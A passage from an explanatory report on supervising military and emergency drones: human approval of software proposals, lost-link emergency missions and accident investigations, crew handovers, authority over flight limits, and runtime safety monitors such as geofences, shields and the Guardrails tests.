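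Standard words help here, and McChrystal ordered training in them. Reading an instruction back also helps if the reply includes the reason as well as the task. "Two helicopters to Khod" would have sounded right to everyone, but adding "where troops are under fire" would have given the ground commander a chance to say that the troops weren't under fire.

Reports going to the commander need the same care as orders coming from him. The screeners' information went from the screener to the coordinator, then to the pilot, the controller and the ground commander. If each of those four exchanges had an independent 80 per cent chance of preserving a doubt, the doubt would reach the commander only 41 per cent of the time. A direct line would be more reliable, but a commander in a fight can't listen to every analyst. One compromise would be to let analysts interrupt only on a few agreed subjects, such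 as children or a change of direction. The people relaying a report should also separate observation from interpretation. The U.S. Army's later guidance warned against describing vehicles as "flanking" because the word suggests a hostile manoeuvre, whereas "moving west" only describes what was seen.

### When a person approves a bad proposal from a machine

The Uruzgan and Kabul inquiries offer little direct evidence about how well people catch a machine's mistakes, because software did not propose the target in either case. The 1999 Global Hawk accident at Edwards is more relevant, because people missed the planning software's mistake despite having much longer to find it than a crew has in flight.

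Designers might try to solve this by having the machine explain its decisions. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes such a design for DroneResponse, a system of several small drones for emergencies such as river rescues. When a drone's vision software detects someone in the water with enough confidence, the drone starts tracking the person and prompts a human to confirm the sighting. For each decision, the software records the information it used and a readable reason. Operators can also change a drone's permissions during the mission. For example, they can make it wait for confirmation before tracking anyone in weather unlike that in the software's training images.

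The researchers developed the design with firefighters and other emergency workers, and showed that the same scheme could describe a second mission, a building fire. This is evidence that designers can use the scheme to specify who decides what, but not that a tired operator will reject a false sighting. An explanation can also mislead. If software had labelled the Uruzgan vehicles "flanking" and given their westward turn as the reason, the crew would probably have found this convincing.

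Human approval also becomes less reliable when routes arrive faster than an operator can check them. Suppose software proposes one new route a minute for a group of drones, and an operator needs two minutes to check each route against fuel, airspace and the lost-link plan. The operator can check only 30 of the 60 routes that arrive each hour. If the operator approves the other 30 unchecked, and 5 per cent of all routes have a serious fault, an average of half of the three faulty routes will be approved each hour, even if the operator makes no mistakes in checking. The log will show 60 human approvals, including the 30 for routes that nobody checked.

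The software could suggest changes less often or group small ones together, since asking the operator to concentrate harder won't fix this. An automatic check could discard every route that breaks a fuel or airspace limit before the operator sees it, leaving more time for questions that need judgement, such as whether the drone is looking for the right person. To measure how many faults the operator catches, the system could also occasionally send a route with a known fault, which it would never let a drone fly.

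Designers also have to decide what a drone should do if the operator doesn't answer. If it has proposed an attack, it should treat silence as a refusal. For other actions, the right default depends on the task. A drone with a low battery normally flies home without asking. But after talking to the U.S. Navy, DroneResponse's designers considered the case of a sailor who has fallen overboard with no boat or second drone nearby. Their drone would cancel its return, land in the water beside the sailor and act as a beacon, unless a person ordered it home.

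## What happens when the link fails or control changes hands?

A drone that loses its link cannot receive new instructions, so it has to follow instructions a crew stored earlier, such as the emergency mission on a Reaper or Predator. Some aircraft have crashed because the emergency mission was out of date, and at least one crashed because its crew wrongly believed it was flying its emergency mission.

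### From a lost signal to the flight home

A command link carries the crew's inputs to the aircraft, and a return link brings back video and instrument readings. If only the return link fails, the crew's screens freeze, but the aircraft still responds to the controls.

The emergency mission starts when commands stop arriving. Details vary between aircraft and software versions, but the sequence is usually something like this:

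1. The flight computer detects that it is no longer receiving valid commands.
2. The aircraft flies on or circles for a short time, in case the link comes back.
3. It turns towards the start of the stored route and climbs or descends to a stored altitude.
4. It flies the route, which is a series of points with an altitude for each.
5. It circles at a holding point, normally near its home airfield, while a crew there tries to reach it by direct radio.
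6. Once a crew has control again, the aircraft can land.

Direct radio needs a clear line of sight, so its range depends on the aircraft's altitude. Over flat ground, the range in nautical miles is roughly 1.23 times the square root of the altitude in feet, or about 146 nautical miles at 14,000 feet and 78 at 4,000. Mountains can shorten it a great deal.

A crew that has lost only the return link can still send commands but can't see their effects. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation*, on a Predator that disappeared over Afghanistan in July 2011, describes the checklist for this situation. The crew switches off the command link too, which pilots call muting the aircraft, so that the aircraft will start its emergency mission and behave predictably. The crew in 2011 followed the checklist, but the aircraft never flew its emergency mission, and investigators could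 not find out why.

The right response also depends on the phase of flight, since an aircraft that has just landed shouldn't climb to regain a signal. A Reaper lost in August 2023 had been on the runway for three seconds when its command link failed. According to the U.S. Air Force, the software switched to a separate set of responses for an aircraft moving fast on the ground, which included setting the engine automatically.

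### The wrong route home

After a diversion, the stored route may be a stale plan, and the aircraft will still follow it.

In 2017, a mission crew flew a Reaper back towards its base and handed it to the launch and recovery crew there without deleting the old points from its emergency mission. The local pilot tried to send a new emergency mission, but it never reached the aircraft. According to Air Force Times' *Air Force investigation finds Reaper crashed after signal lost* (2018), the transmission failed because the pilot had powered down a modem on the aircraft that connected it to the crew, and because another Reaper on the ground was transmitting at high power and interfering with the signal.

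The local crew lost the return link and, about a minute later, cut the command link, as the emergency procedure required. The aircraft then began the mission crew's emergency mission, the last one it had received. It flew away from the airfield with its transmitters off and too little fuel to visit all the old points and return. The U.S. Air Force reports that it crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the return link failed.

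The figures from the invented Reaper flight illustrate the fuel problem. If the aircraft reaches its base with 400 pounds of fuel and burns 160 pounds an hour, it can stay up for two and a half hours. A stored route that starts in the valley, an hour and 40 minutes away, needs three hours and 20 minutes for the round trip. The aircraft would run out of fuel 50 minutes from home, although the same route was safe that morning.

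The altitude programmed for a lost link can also become outdated. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found an example at U.S. Customs and Border Protection, which flies the same type of aircraft. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes a pilot who entered a lost-link altitude for the take-off area and left it unchanged after flying on to areas that needed a higher one. If the link had failed there, the aircraft could have dropped out of its reserved airspace and would have been harder to reach by radio.

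### When crews must update it

Besides the hourly check, the U.S. Air Force manual of January 2023 requires Reaper crews to change the emergency mission in several situations:

- On the way home from an area beyond direct radio range, typically 70 nautical miles, pilots delete each point as they pass it, until the whole emergency mission lies within range of the launch and recovery crew. They must do this even if the aircraft will land automatically.
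- Pilots update the route to account for bad weather, threats, terrain and restricted airspace.
- At or below 5,000 feet above the ground, crews update the mission and its starting point continuously, so that the aircraft will clear high ground whenever the link fails.

Low flying has the strictest rule because the aircraft could hit a hill while turning towards its stored route. Crews normally stay at least one nautical mile from any terrain that rises to within 1,000 feet of the aircraft's altitude. When manoeuvring freely, they must add room for the wind and for the worst turn the aircraft could make after losing its link. They don't need the extra room on a fixed route with a current emergency mission, because the aircraft would continue along the route.

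None of these rules lists a new task as a reason for an update, but a diversion of any distance changes the terrain, airspace and weather the aircraft encounters, so in practice the second rule applies. The safest time to redraw the route is before the aircraft leaves its old area. The crew should then confirm that the aircraft has the new version, because the update the pilot sent in 2017 never arrived.

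Even a confirmed emergency mission can later become corrupted. In January 2016, a Predator's faulty computer memory probably corrupted its emergency mission after the first warnings had appeared. The U.S. Air Force reports that the aircraft lost its link and flew towards a point and altitude that nobody had planned, descending until it hit the ground. A check of the mission ten minutes earlier might have found nothing wrong.

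### The Predator that was not flying home

On 8 March 2016, a crew at Creech in Nevada took control of a Predator on a combat support mission in the Middle East. The pilot had just finished training and had 74 hours on the Predator. An instructor joined them unannounced. According to the U.S. Air Force report, the crew forgot to update the emergency mission while discussing the correct climbing speed, and flew past its first point. At 14:54, as the pilot tried to correct this, a software fault locked the pilot's workstation and both links failed.

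The crew had one checklist for a locked workstation and another for a lost link, but none for both at once. The pilot wanted to deal with the workstation first, but the instructor steered the crew to the lost-link checklist. Its first step was to disable the command link, which they couldn't do from a locked workstation. They went back to the workstation checklist, and by 15:06 they had moved control to the sensor operator's workstation.

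That workstation has the same levers as the pilot's, but some of them do different jobs. When control moved across, the sensor operator's zoom lever became the throttle, and it was all the way back, at idle. The checklist did not include a step for matching it to the pilot's throttle.

Both links then worked for five to seven seconds. The display showed the aircraft heading south on its emergency mission before it froze again. The wing's operations centre phoned to say that a satellite station had muted the command link. The instructor asked for it to be restored, hoping to regain contact. The command link came back but the return link did not, so nothing changed on the crew's screens. They still believed that the aircraft was flying itself home.

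The drone was following their controls. The autopilot turned it back to the north-west, the last heading the pilot had set. The pilot had also set the autopilot to hold a constant airspeed, and with the engine at idle, the drone could do that only by descending. Radar controllers lost sight of it at 15:14, and it probably hit the ground about seven minutes later.

The investigator blamed the idle throttle and the lack of an indication that the command link was still working. He also criticised both checklists. More experienced pilots avoided switching to the second workstation by muting the aircraft, then either resetting the locked workstation or moving to a spare control station. The investigator considered this clearly better, though it departed from the checklist. The instructor's presence made things worse, because the pilot and instructor each thought the other had taken charge.

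General Atomics traced the lost return link to incorrect encryption keys in the second workstation. The investigator gave this little weight because crews lost the return link so often. But if the failure was that common, crews must often have been unsure whether the aircraft was still receiving their commands, which is a strong reason to give them a separate indicator. A month earlier, another Predator lost its usable return link during a descent but kept responding to its crew, and according to the U.S. Air Force, the pilot's inputs sent it into a spin.

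### A station with the wrong settings

On 24 November 2015, a Reaper's generator failed, leaving the aircraft on battery power. It was 80 minutes from its home airfield and 20 minutes from another, and the rules called for landing at the closer one. The mission crew asked to hand the aircraft over to the launch and recovery crew there.

They reached the wing operations director only after leaving a message and calling again, and did not get the radio frequencies until 14:05, about 50 minutes after the first warning. At about 14:32, with the aircraft at 14,000 feet, the new crew typed "ours" in the chat room to confirm that they had control. The engine immediately went into reverse thrust, which pilots normally use to slow down on the ground. The aircraft stalled and lost 8,000 feet in less than a minute.

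The new crew asked the mission crew to take the aircraft back. They did, but all three units that operate the flight controls had failed, and the instructor pilot steered it into unpopulated ground. The new crew then admitted in the chat room that their throttle settings were wrong. Their station could fly both Predators and Reapers, and they had not calibrated it for a Reaper. The U.S. Air Force found that this caused the crash.

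The handover took place 77 minutes after the generator warning, by which time the aircraft could have been almost home. Its battery might not have lasted that long, and the crew could not have known how long the arrangements would take. But diverting to the nearest airfield is a poor rule if the crew there isn't ready. In December 2014, another Reaper with a failed generator reached an emergency station so late that, by the time the crew there gained control, its battery was too weak for a safe landing. They ditched it in the mountains, according to the U.S. Air Force.

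The 2023 manual makes the receiving pilot responsible for completing every checklist needed to take control, even if others say they have already done them. The Air Force also discourages one crew from setting up a station for another.

### The lever near Nogales

At about 03:50 on 25 April 2006, a Predator B (the manufacturer's name for the Reaper) crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona, while Customs and Border Protection was flying it along the Mexican border. Nobody was hurt. The crash led to the safety board's best-known drone investigation.

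The pilot's workstation had locked up, so he moved control to the camera operator's workstation. One lever there adjusted the camera's iris, and operators usually left it in the middle. When the workstation was used to fly the aircraft, the same lever controlled the engine, and the middle position shut off the fuel. The checklist included moving the lever forward before transferring control, but the pilot did not consult it. He had 27 hours on the Predator B and 519 on an earlier Predator whose station had no such lever.

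The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height, but not why. The second workstation wasn't showing engine readings on its main display, and every fault had the same warning tone. To save its battery, the aircraft switched off its satellite link and its transponder, the device that reports its identity and altitude to air traffic control. The pilot then sent the aircraft into its lost-link route. It began to fly the route correctly, but with its engine stopped, it descended too low for radio contact. The NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the problem quickly.

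The workstations had locked up nine times in three months, including twice before take-off that day. Staff usually just restarted them. In 2004, a similar switch had shut down the engine of a nearly identical Coast Guard aircraft, but that crew got it running again. In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, an MIT study, Carrigan, Long and colleagues argue that further underlying errors, which the safety board did not address, contributed to the accident.

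The board made 17 recommendations to the border agency, including a design that prevented accidental engine shutdowns and warnings ranked by urgency. It said lost-link routes should keep the risk to people on the ground low, give crews the best chance of regaining contact, and lead to a safe crash site if contact wasn't regained. At the time, an aircraft that stayed out of contact would circle until it ran out of fuel and came down somewhere along its route. The board also asked for pilots to learn what the aircraft would do after losing its link, for a transponder that kept working without the engine, and for a way to restart the engine when the aircraft was out of direct radio range. The Reaper lost in August 2025 tried to restart its own engine, so the type has since gained at least part of that ability.

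### Which instructions are in force?

In each of these accidents, the aircraft was following instructions that its crew did not know it had, or did not intend.

| Accident | What the crew believed or intended | What the aircraft did |
|---|---|---|
| Nogales, 2006 | Control would move to another workstation with the engine running | Shut off its fuel |
| Reaper, 2015 | The new station would fly it normally | Went into reverse thrust |
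| Predator, March 2016 | It was flying home on its emergency mission | Flew north-west with its engine at idle |
| Reaper, 2017 | It would use the local crew's emergency mission | Flew the previous crew's |

Better training would help, and designers can also remove some of the opportunities for error. After Nogales, General Atomics or its customer proposed blocking any transfer of control while the levers on the two workstations were in different positions. The board could not judge the change because neither had released the details. A decade later, the Predator's crew transferred control to a workstation whose throttle was at idle, so that aircraft's station either lacked such protection or had a version that didn't cover the throttle.

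The aircraft could also report which instructions it is following, but that report would travel over the return link, so the crew would lose it when they needed it most. A more robust design would have the ground station acknowledge the aircraft's reports in each command it sends. If the acknowledgements stopped, the aircraft could treat the whole connection as lost and start its emergency mission, even if commands were still arriving. The Predator in March 2016 would then probably have continued flying home. Because the return link drops so often, the aircraft would have to wait before starting the emergency mission. The crew would also need a way to override it if they had a good reason to keep flying without the aircraft's reports.

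### Changing crews

A shift change can create the same kind of disagreement without a technical fault. The Predator lost in 2011 was on its fifth crew, counting the launch crew and those who covered breaks. Its pilot had taken control ten and a half hours into the flight, and its sensor operator had taken over four and a half hours after that.

The U.S. Air Force requires a separate briefing for each person who takes over. It must cover at least the weather, the emergency mission, fuel, objectives, what the aircraft is carrying, communications, diversion airfields and risks. The outgoing crew must mention faults and anything unusual. The incoming crew must make sure they have heard it all, and their pilot decides whether it is safe to change over. Only one position may change at a time, so somebody who knows the flight is always watching.

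These rules work well for facts about the aircraft. In 2011 the incoming pilot learned that a navigation unit had failed several hours earlier. In December 2024, a Reaper's engine lost all power over the Mediterranean as two pilots were reviewing the flight before swapping. The pilot who was flying stayed at the controls until the aircraft hit the sea 23 minutes later, according to Task & Purpose's *Details in an Air Force crash report open window on drone flights* (2025). Investigators found no fault with the crew.

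Reasons and doubts are easier to lose. Suppose an outgoing pilot says "stay above 12,000 feet" but doesn't explain that rescue helicopters are using the valley until two o'clock. The new pilot may treat the height as a preference and descend at one o'clock for a better picture. Or he may stay above 12,000 feet all afternoon and miss what he was sent to find because of cloud he could have flown under after two. Doubts can also be dropped, so that "one man carrying a rifle, or possibly a shovel" becomes "one armed man".

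The required list includes objectives, but not who set them, why, or what the last crew was unsure about. Good crews will pass this on anyway, and squadrons can expand their briefings. Briefings would ideally include the reason for each instruction that changed in flight and when that instruction stops applying.

### Return, hold, finish or continue

Someone has to decide in advance what the aircraft should do when it stops receiving instructions. Suppose the invented Reaper loses its link at 20:30 over the hills where the helicopter crashed, with 1,360 pounds of fuel left and a two-and-a-half-hour flight back to base.

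If the aircraft returns at once, it gets home at 23:00 with 960 pounds of fuel. Returning saves the aircraft, brings it within reach of the local crew's radio, and lets everyone else predict where it will go. But it also leaves the people on the ground without the aircraft's help, perhaps because of an interruption that would have lasted two minutes.

If the drone holds its position, it can resume the search as soon as the link recovers, but it must leave by midnight to land with its reserve. Without that limit, it would circle until its fuel ran out at 05:00 and might come down near the rescuers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* describes a similar mistake by the crew of a Reaper with a failing battery. The crew planned to crash the aircraft into the sea near a U.S. vessel, and the pilot set it to circle there shortly before the connection failed. It circled for more than two hours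 until it ran out of fuel. Investigators concluded that the crew could have saved it by setting its emergency mission to return to the launch and recovery crew.

Finishing the last task makes most sense when the work is harmless and already planned, such as photographing a list of bridges and storing the pictures on board. Tasks that involve weapons need stricter rules. Finishing the task also prevents an enemy from ending a mission just by jamming the link. But the drone can't find out if someone has cancelled the task or sent another aircraft into the same airspace.

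Continuing on intent would let the aircraft choose new actions that serve the commander's purpose. The Reaper might predict that survivors would walk downhill and move its search to the next valley. That could save lives during a long outage, when a fixed plan is least likely to suit the situation. But a rescue helicopter might be working in that valley, and the rescue commander would no longer know where the drone was. With the link down, the commander also couldn't send the drone an objection, which a human crew acting on intent could usually receive.

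For most surveillance flights, a sensible default when the link fails is to hold briefly, finish only the work that the crew approved for this situation, and leave for home while there is still enough fuel. The crew should reconsider this plan after each new task, because ten minutes of holding may suit a quiet road but not a valley full of helicopters.

### What civil airspace requires

Air traffic controllers can't redirect a drone that has lost its link, so they need to know its route to move other aircraft out of its way. Customs and Border Protection was supposed to share changes to its lost-link routes with the Federal Aviation Administration and its controllers. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the agency had changed its routes without telling the controllers. The board recommended regular meetings between controllers and drone pilots, with lost-link routes on the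 agenda.

In the United States, a drone that has lost its link can now transmit the transponder code 7400. Under Federal Aviation Administration instructions, controllers who see the code look up the lost-link procedure in the aircraft's approval and clear the way for the aircraft. If it departs from that procedure, they treat the situation as an emergency. The European Union's 2019 product rules similarly require several classes of small drones to have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link, or to end the flight with less danger to people in the air and on the ground.

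Both approaches favour predictable behaviour over cleverness. They also add a step to dynamic tasking in shared airspace, because a crew that redraws its emergency mission after a diversion must tell the controllers. Otherwise, the controllers may clear the old route while the aircraft flies the new one.

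## How can limits hold when the objective changes?

The fuel reserve, the forbidden areas and the rules of engagement still apply when a crew changes a drone's objective, so people or software must check each new task against them. Software works well for fuel and airspace limits, because it can calculate whether a plan breaks them, but less well for a rule such as "avoid people", which depends on what the drone's sensors can detect.

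### Who may change a limit

Limits fall into four kinds, and different people should be able to change each of them.

| Kind | Example | Who may change it in flight | What the aircraft should verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | Fuel on board, stall speed, glide range | Nobody, although a crew can correct a wrong estimate | The estimate, against its own sensors |
| Standing rule | Minimum fuel at landing, rules of engagement | The authority that issued the rule | That authority's signature, the flight it covers and its expiry time |
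| Mission-specific limit | Ten miles from a border, or above 12,000 feet until two o'clock | The commander who set it, or a superior | The commander's signature, the mission number and the expiry time |
| Preference | A quiet approach, a picture every hour | The crew or the unit it supports | That the command came from the crew in control |

No order can change a physical limit such as an aircraft's glide range, though a crew may discover that ice has shortened that range. Standing rules often allow exceptions, but only the authority behind the rule can grant them. Air Combat Command's single-mission waivers for Global Hawk planning are a good model. The commander who set a mission-specific limit should decide whether to change it, because that commander knows the reason for it.

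Adding a limit should be easier than removing one. If a helicopter enters a valley, any controller should be able to ban the drone from the valley at once, but only the controller who set the ban or a superior should be able to lift it. Even a new ban needs a check, because it might cut off the drone's route home.

On a Reaper, people do most of this checking. The crew decides whether a request comes from someone entitled to make it before the pilot acts on it. An aircraft that took orders directly would need to check them in software, for example with digital signatures. The sender's computer uses a secret key to calculate a code from the message, and the aircraft checks the code with a matching public key. If the message includes a serial number and an expiry time, the aircraft can reject an old order that someone has recorded and sent again.

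The aircraft also needs a list of which key may change which limit. The software in Agrawal and colleagues' emergency drones similarly checks its current permissions before it makes a decision. A second list could record who may edit each permission.

A signature shows who sent an order, but not whether the order is safe. In *Synthesis of Admissible Shields*, Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2019) list several ways a legitimate command can go wrong. A tired operator may forget a safety rule or misunderstand how the planning software will carry out a command. The planning software may have a fault, or another program may corrupt a waypoint while converting or transmitting it. Of these errors, a signature would catch only a waypoint that changed after the operator signed it, so the aircraft also has to check the content of each order.

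### The task check

The task check accepts a new task only if at least one plan meets three conditions:

1. The plan achieves the task.
2. The aircraft stays within every constraint for the whole of the plan.
3. At every point on the plan, the aircraft has a fallback that also stays within every constraint and ends somewhere safe.

Engineers can write this as mathematics. Let x be the aircraft's state, which includes its position, speed and fuel. Each constraint becomes a function h(x) that is zero or positive as long as the aircraft obeys it. For the border limit, h could be the distance to the border minus ten miles. The safe set S contains every state that satisfies all the constraints:

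S = {x : h₁(x) ≥ 0, h₂(x) ≥ 0, …}

If p(t) is the planned state at time t, the second condition requires p(t) to be in S at all times. The third requires a path from each p(t) that stays in S and reaches a backup set C within S. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) defines a backup set as one in which some controller can keep the aircraft forever. A drone circling over its base does not meet this definition because it will run out of fuel, so for a long-endurance drone, C has to be on the ground.

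*Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning method called gatekeeper. The software takes the first part of its preferred path and adds a fallback path to the end. If the whole combined path stays within the limits, the aircraft commits to it. Otherwise, the aircraft keeps following the last path it committed to, which already ends in a fallback. The software repeats this check throughout the flight.

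The aircraft always has a safe path because it starts with one and replaces it only with another safe path. A rejected task does no harm because the aircraft keeps its old plan until a new one passes the safety check.

### Twelve hours of fuel

Suppose a drone has 12 hours of fuel and must land with 1.5 hours' worth left. Staff want it to watch a new site for five hours. The site is two hours away and five hours from base. The time available there is:

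12 − 1.5 − 2 − 5 = 3.5 hours

This assumes that the crew can bring the drone home by the direct route. If the link fails, the drone will follow its stored route, which avoids a mountain range and takes six hours. The link could fail in the last minute at the site, so the drone has to keep enough fuel for the longer route:

12 − 1.5 − 2 − 6 = 2.5 hours

The crew must refuse the five-hour task or offer to watch the site for 2.5 hours. Staff could then accept the offer, send a second aircraft for the remaining time, or ask planners for a shorter lost-link route. Even a lost-link route as short as the direct one would add at most an hour to the watch, so the five-hour task would still not fit.

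The five-hour task fits exactly if the crew leaves out the reserve and assumes the link will hold, since 12 − 2 − 5 = 5. Someone doing a quick sum under pressure could easily accept the task, and the drone would reach its base with empty tanks.

The time available at the site also changes during the flight. If a headwind made the lost-link route take a tenth longer, that time would fall to 1.9 hours. The crew or the software should therefore repeat the calculation as the drone burns fuel and new forecasts arrive.

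*ISAC-Enabled On-Demand UAV Charging for Wireless Rechargeable Sensor Networks* (2026) applies nearly the same test to a small drone that recharges sensors on the ground. The drone adds a sensor to its queue only if it has enough energy to fly there, hover while charging it, and return with a reserve. Otherwise, the sensor waits for the next mission. Testing each request on arrival keeps the drone from building a queue of individually reasonable stops that it can't finish.

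Naveed and colleagues also use gatekeeper for energy, with a charging station as the backup set, and have flown it on a quadrotor that weighs 0.82 kilograms and hovers for 15 minutes. Their method can handle more than energy. For example, a drone navigating by camera becomes less certain of its position until it passes a known landmark, so the software can set a limit on position error and make sure the drone reaches a landmark before exceeding it. These experiments show that the logic works on real aircraft, but they don't test it on a 30-hour flight with changing winds and crew changes.

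A new task can be within the drone's fuel limit and still keep it from completing its mission, for example by making it miss a bridge it must photograph before dark. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks whether a simulated car could still complete its mission after the next command, given its remaining checkpoints, restricted regions and budget. On a drone, staff would have to decide which existing tasks to protect in this way. If they protected all of them, the drone could accept a new task only when it had time to spare.

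### Geofences

A geofence is a boundary that software stops an aircraft from crossing. The software can't wait until the aircraft reaches the line, because a fixed-wing aircraft needs room to turn. The radius of a level turn is

R = V² / (g tan φ)

where V is the aircraft's speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the angle of bank. At the Reaper's listed cruise speed of 230 miles per hour and a bank of 30 degrees, the radius is about 1.2 miles. A Reaper flying straight at a fence would have to start turning at least that far away, or 18 seconds before it would cross. With a 40-knot wind behind it, it would need about 1.5 miles, because the wind would carry it towards the fence during the turn.

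The calculation uses the aircraft's position and speed but not its destination, so the crew can change the objective as often as it likes without weakening the fence. The guarantee does depend on the wind, on how quickly the aircraft can bank, and on an accurate position, because a half-mile navigation error shifts the fence by half a mile.

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report that a quadrotor flying at more than 100 kilometres per hour stopped before a virtual wall in a test. A quadrotor can hover, so it has a much easier fallback than a Reaper, which must keep flying.

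### A monitor between the commands and the controls

A geofence can be part of a broader method called runtime assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor overrides a complex controller when the aircraft is about to break a limit. A well-known example is the automatic ground collision avoidance system on some F-16 fighters. It predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain, and if that path leads to a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, regardless of why the pilot was descending.

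Singletary and colleagues built a gentler version, called Guardrails, which mixes the pilot's command with a safe one:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The backup is a level 180-degree turn. Guardrails continually predicts the aircraft's path if it began this turn now, and finds h, the smallest margin from any limit along that path. It then calculates the backup's share of control, λ = e^(−βh), where β sets how sharply Guardrails intervenes. If h is in seconds and β is 0.2, the backup gets 2 per cent of the control at a margin of 20 seconds, 37 per cent at five seconds, and all of it at zero.

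The proof that the aircraft stays within its limits requires an accurate model of how the aircraft moves, a function that measures the distance from each limit, and a backup manoeuvre that leads to a state the aircraft can safely maintain. The aircraft must also start in a state from which the backup works.

In September 2024, the team tested Guardrails at Edwards Air Force Base on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 the Air Force uses to test flight software. Over five flights and 14 test points, a pilot on board tried to break the limits. The software had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in one test, and behind a geofence in others. In the hardest tests, it enforced a geofence, an altitude floor and an acceleration limit at the same time. During one of these, the pilot repeatedly flew at the limits for ten minutes.

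Singletary and colleagues report success at every test point, and the aircraft never crossed a geofence or an altitude limit. It did exceed the 4 g acceleration limit by fractions of a g. The software had limited the pilot's command correctly, but the aircraft's response to its controls was more complex than the model assumed. Setting the software's limit slightly below the true one would have allowed for this error. The model also ignored wind.

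The aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and Guardrails intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and the team suggests adding limits on its pitch and its angle to the airflow. A monitor enforces only the limits written into it. The lead researcher also runs a company that develops such software, so tests by an independent team would be valuable.

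These results are encouraging for dynamic tasking, because a pilot trying to break every limit tests the monitor at least as hard as a commander who keeps changing the objective. But the backup manoeuvre can become outdated, just as a lost-link route can. If the crew diverts the drone from the sea to a valley, a level turn that was safe over the water may now take it into a hillside. The monitor needs current terrain and airspace data for the new area before the drone arrives.

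Engineers also have to decide how much of the mission should continue after an intervention. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) argues against "safe mode" responses that in effect stop a spacecraft's mission. It proposes guardrails that change a dangerous command as little as possible, and watchdogs that monitor the system's confidence and switch to another controller when it is low. A drone that turns away from a fence can continue its search, and would achieve little if it flew home after every near miss. Flying home is still better if the near miss suggests that the navigation system has failed.

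### Rules about time

Some constraints concern the order or timing of events. A drone may enter a danger area briefly, for example, but not stay there. Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a mathematical language with symbols for "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇). A rule that the drone must be home within ten time steps of a low-battery warning becomes:

□(battery low → ◇[0,10] at home)

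Humphrey and colleagues used rules of this kind to build a shield, a program that reads each waypoint before it reaches the autopilot and replaces any that would break a rule. The six rules for their simulated drone included the battery rule and requirements to leave a restricted zone within two steps, avoid staying where communication was poor, and check a ground sensor's report within seven steps.

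In one example, an operator orders the drone to watch a place inside the restricted zone and stay there. The shield lets the drone in, then replaces the command to stay with a waypoint outside. The operator's planning software still calculates as if the drone were inside, so the drone may not be able to reach the next planned waypoint directly. The shield then has to change that command too, and the planned and actual positions could differ indefinitely.

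An earlier kind of shield had to return full control within a fixed number of steps, and Humphrey and colleagues found that no such shield could exist for this mission. Their shield always enforces the rules and catches up with the operator's plan when the commands allow it, such as when the operator tells the drone to wait. The operator's display should show every command that the shield changed. Otherwise, the crew could be as wrong about what the aircraft is doing as the Predator crew was in March 2016.

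The computer took 12 seconds to build a shield for one rule on a map of 15 waypoints, and 690 seconds for that rule and the battery rule together. None of the reported runs combined all six rules. The shield depends on the map and the rules, so a new objective on the same map doesn't require a new shield. A crew couldn't wait for a rebuild after every new order.

The proofs behind such programs also depend on assumptions about the outside world. In one example from *Synthesis of Run-To-Completion Controllers for Discrete Event Systems* (2020), no controller can guarantee that a survey drone will keep landing, because the mathematical model allows an endless stream of battery warnings that could leave the drone no chance to act. An engineer can rule this out with an extra assumption, but a poorly chosen one may allow a controller that satisfies the landing rule by landing only when the battery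 is critical, and never finishes the survey.

Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues point out in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) that a proof covers the model, not the real system. If a step in the model lasts one minute and a headwind stretches it to two, a drone that gets home within ten steps may still run out of power. Some planners guard against delays by looking for slack in the timing. In an example from *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023), one drone must be in its zone from time 29 to 31, and another must reach a second zone by time 20. The best plan can run three time units early or late without breaking either rule.

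### Plans that allow for operator error

In plan synthesis, software searches for a whole plan that satisfies the rules instead of correcting commands one at a time. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe an example that includes the operator in the calculation. A drone watches six places along a road network. The software flies most of the route, while the operator points the camera, decides whether to circle again for a better picture, and chooses the next road at three of the places.

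In the model, the operator is less likely to take a good picture when the workload is high, and less likely still after a certain number of camera tasks. In one version, the probability is 90 per cent at low workload and 80 per cent at high workload, and the two workloads are equally likely. A fresh operator then needs an average of 1.2 attempts at each place. If fatigue cut these probabilities by 30 per cent, the average would rise to 1.7. Each circuit takes time, so a plan that assumed a perfect picture every time would leave the drone behind schedule and possibly short of fuel.

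The software also assigns probabilities to the operator's choice of road. It can then look for a route that keeps the chance of entering a restricted zone low, even if the operator sometimes picks a poor road. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues show that missions take longer as the modelled operator becomes less skilled or tires sooner. This result follows from how they built the model and doesn't show that the chosen numbers describe real crews. A squadron would have to measure its own operators, and they may object to being measured.

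Stricter requirements leave less room for the operator's choices. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) describes software that alters a person's drone commands just enough to meet a specification. The largest departure from the person's behaviour, where zero means no change, was 0.054 with a 70 per cent success requirement and an expected time of 80 steps, and 0.598 with 90 per cent and 20 steps. A departure as large as the second may make the operator feel that the drone is ignoring instructions, so the crew should learn before the flight how much the software is likely to alter their commands.

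### Onboard management in 2026

*Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management* (Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel, 2026) reviews how cargo drones combine such checks. In existing designs, the aircraft can compare an uploaded plan with a database of forbidden airspace before accepting it. If the plan breaks a limit, the software prompts the operator for another plan or suggests a small correction for approval. The aircraft also needs a holding pattern to fly while it waits for a new part of its mission.

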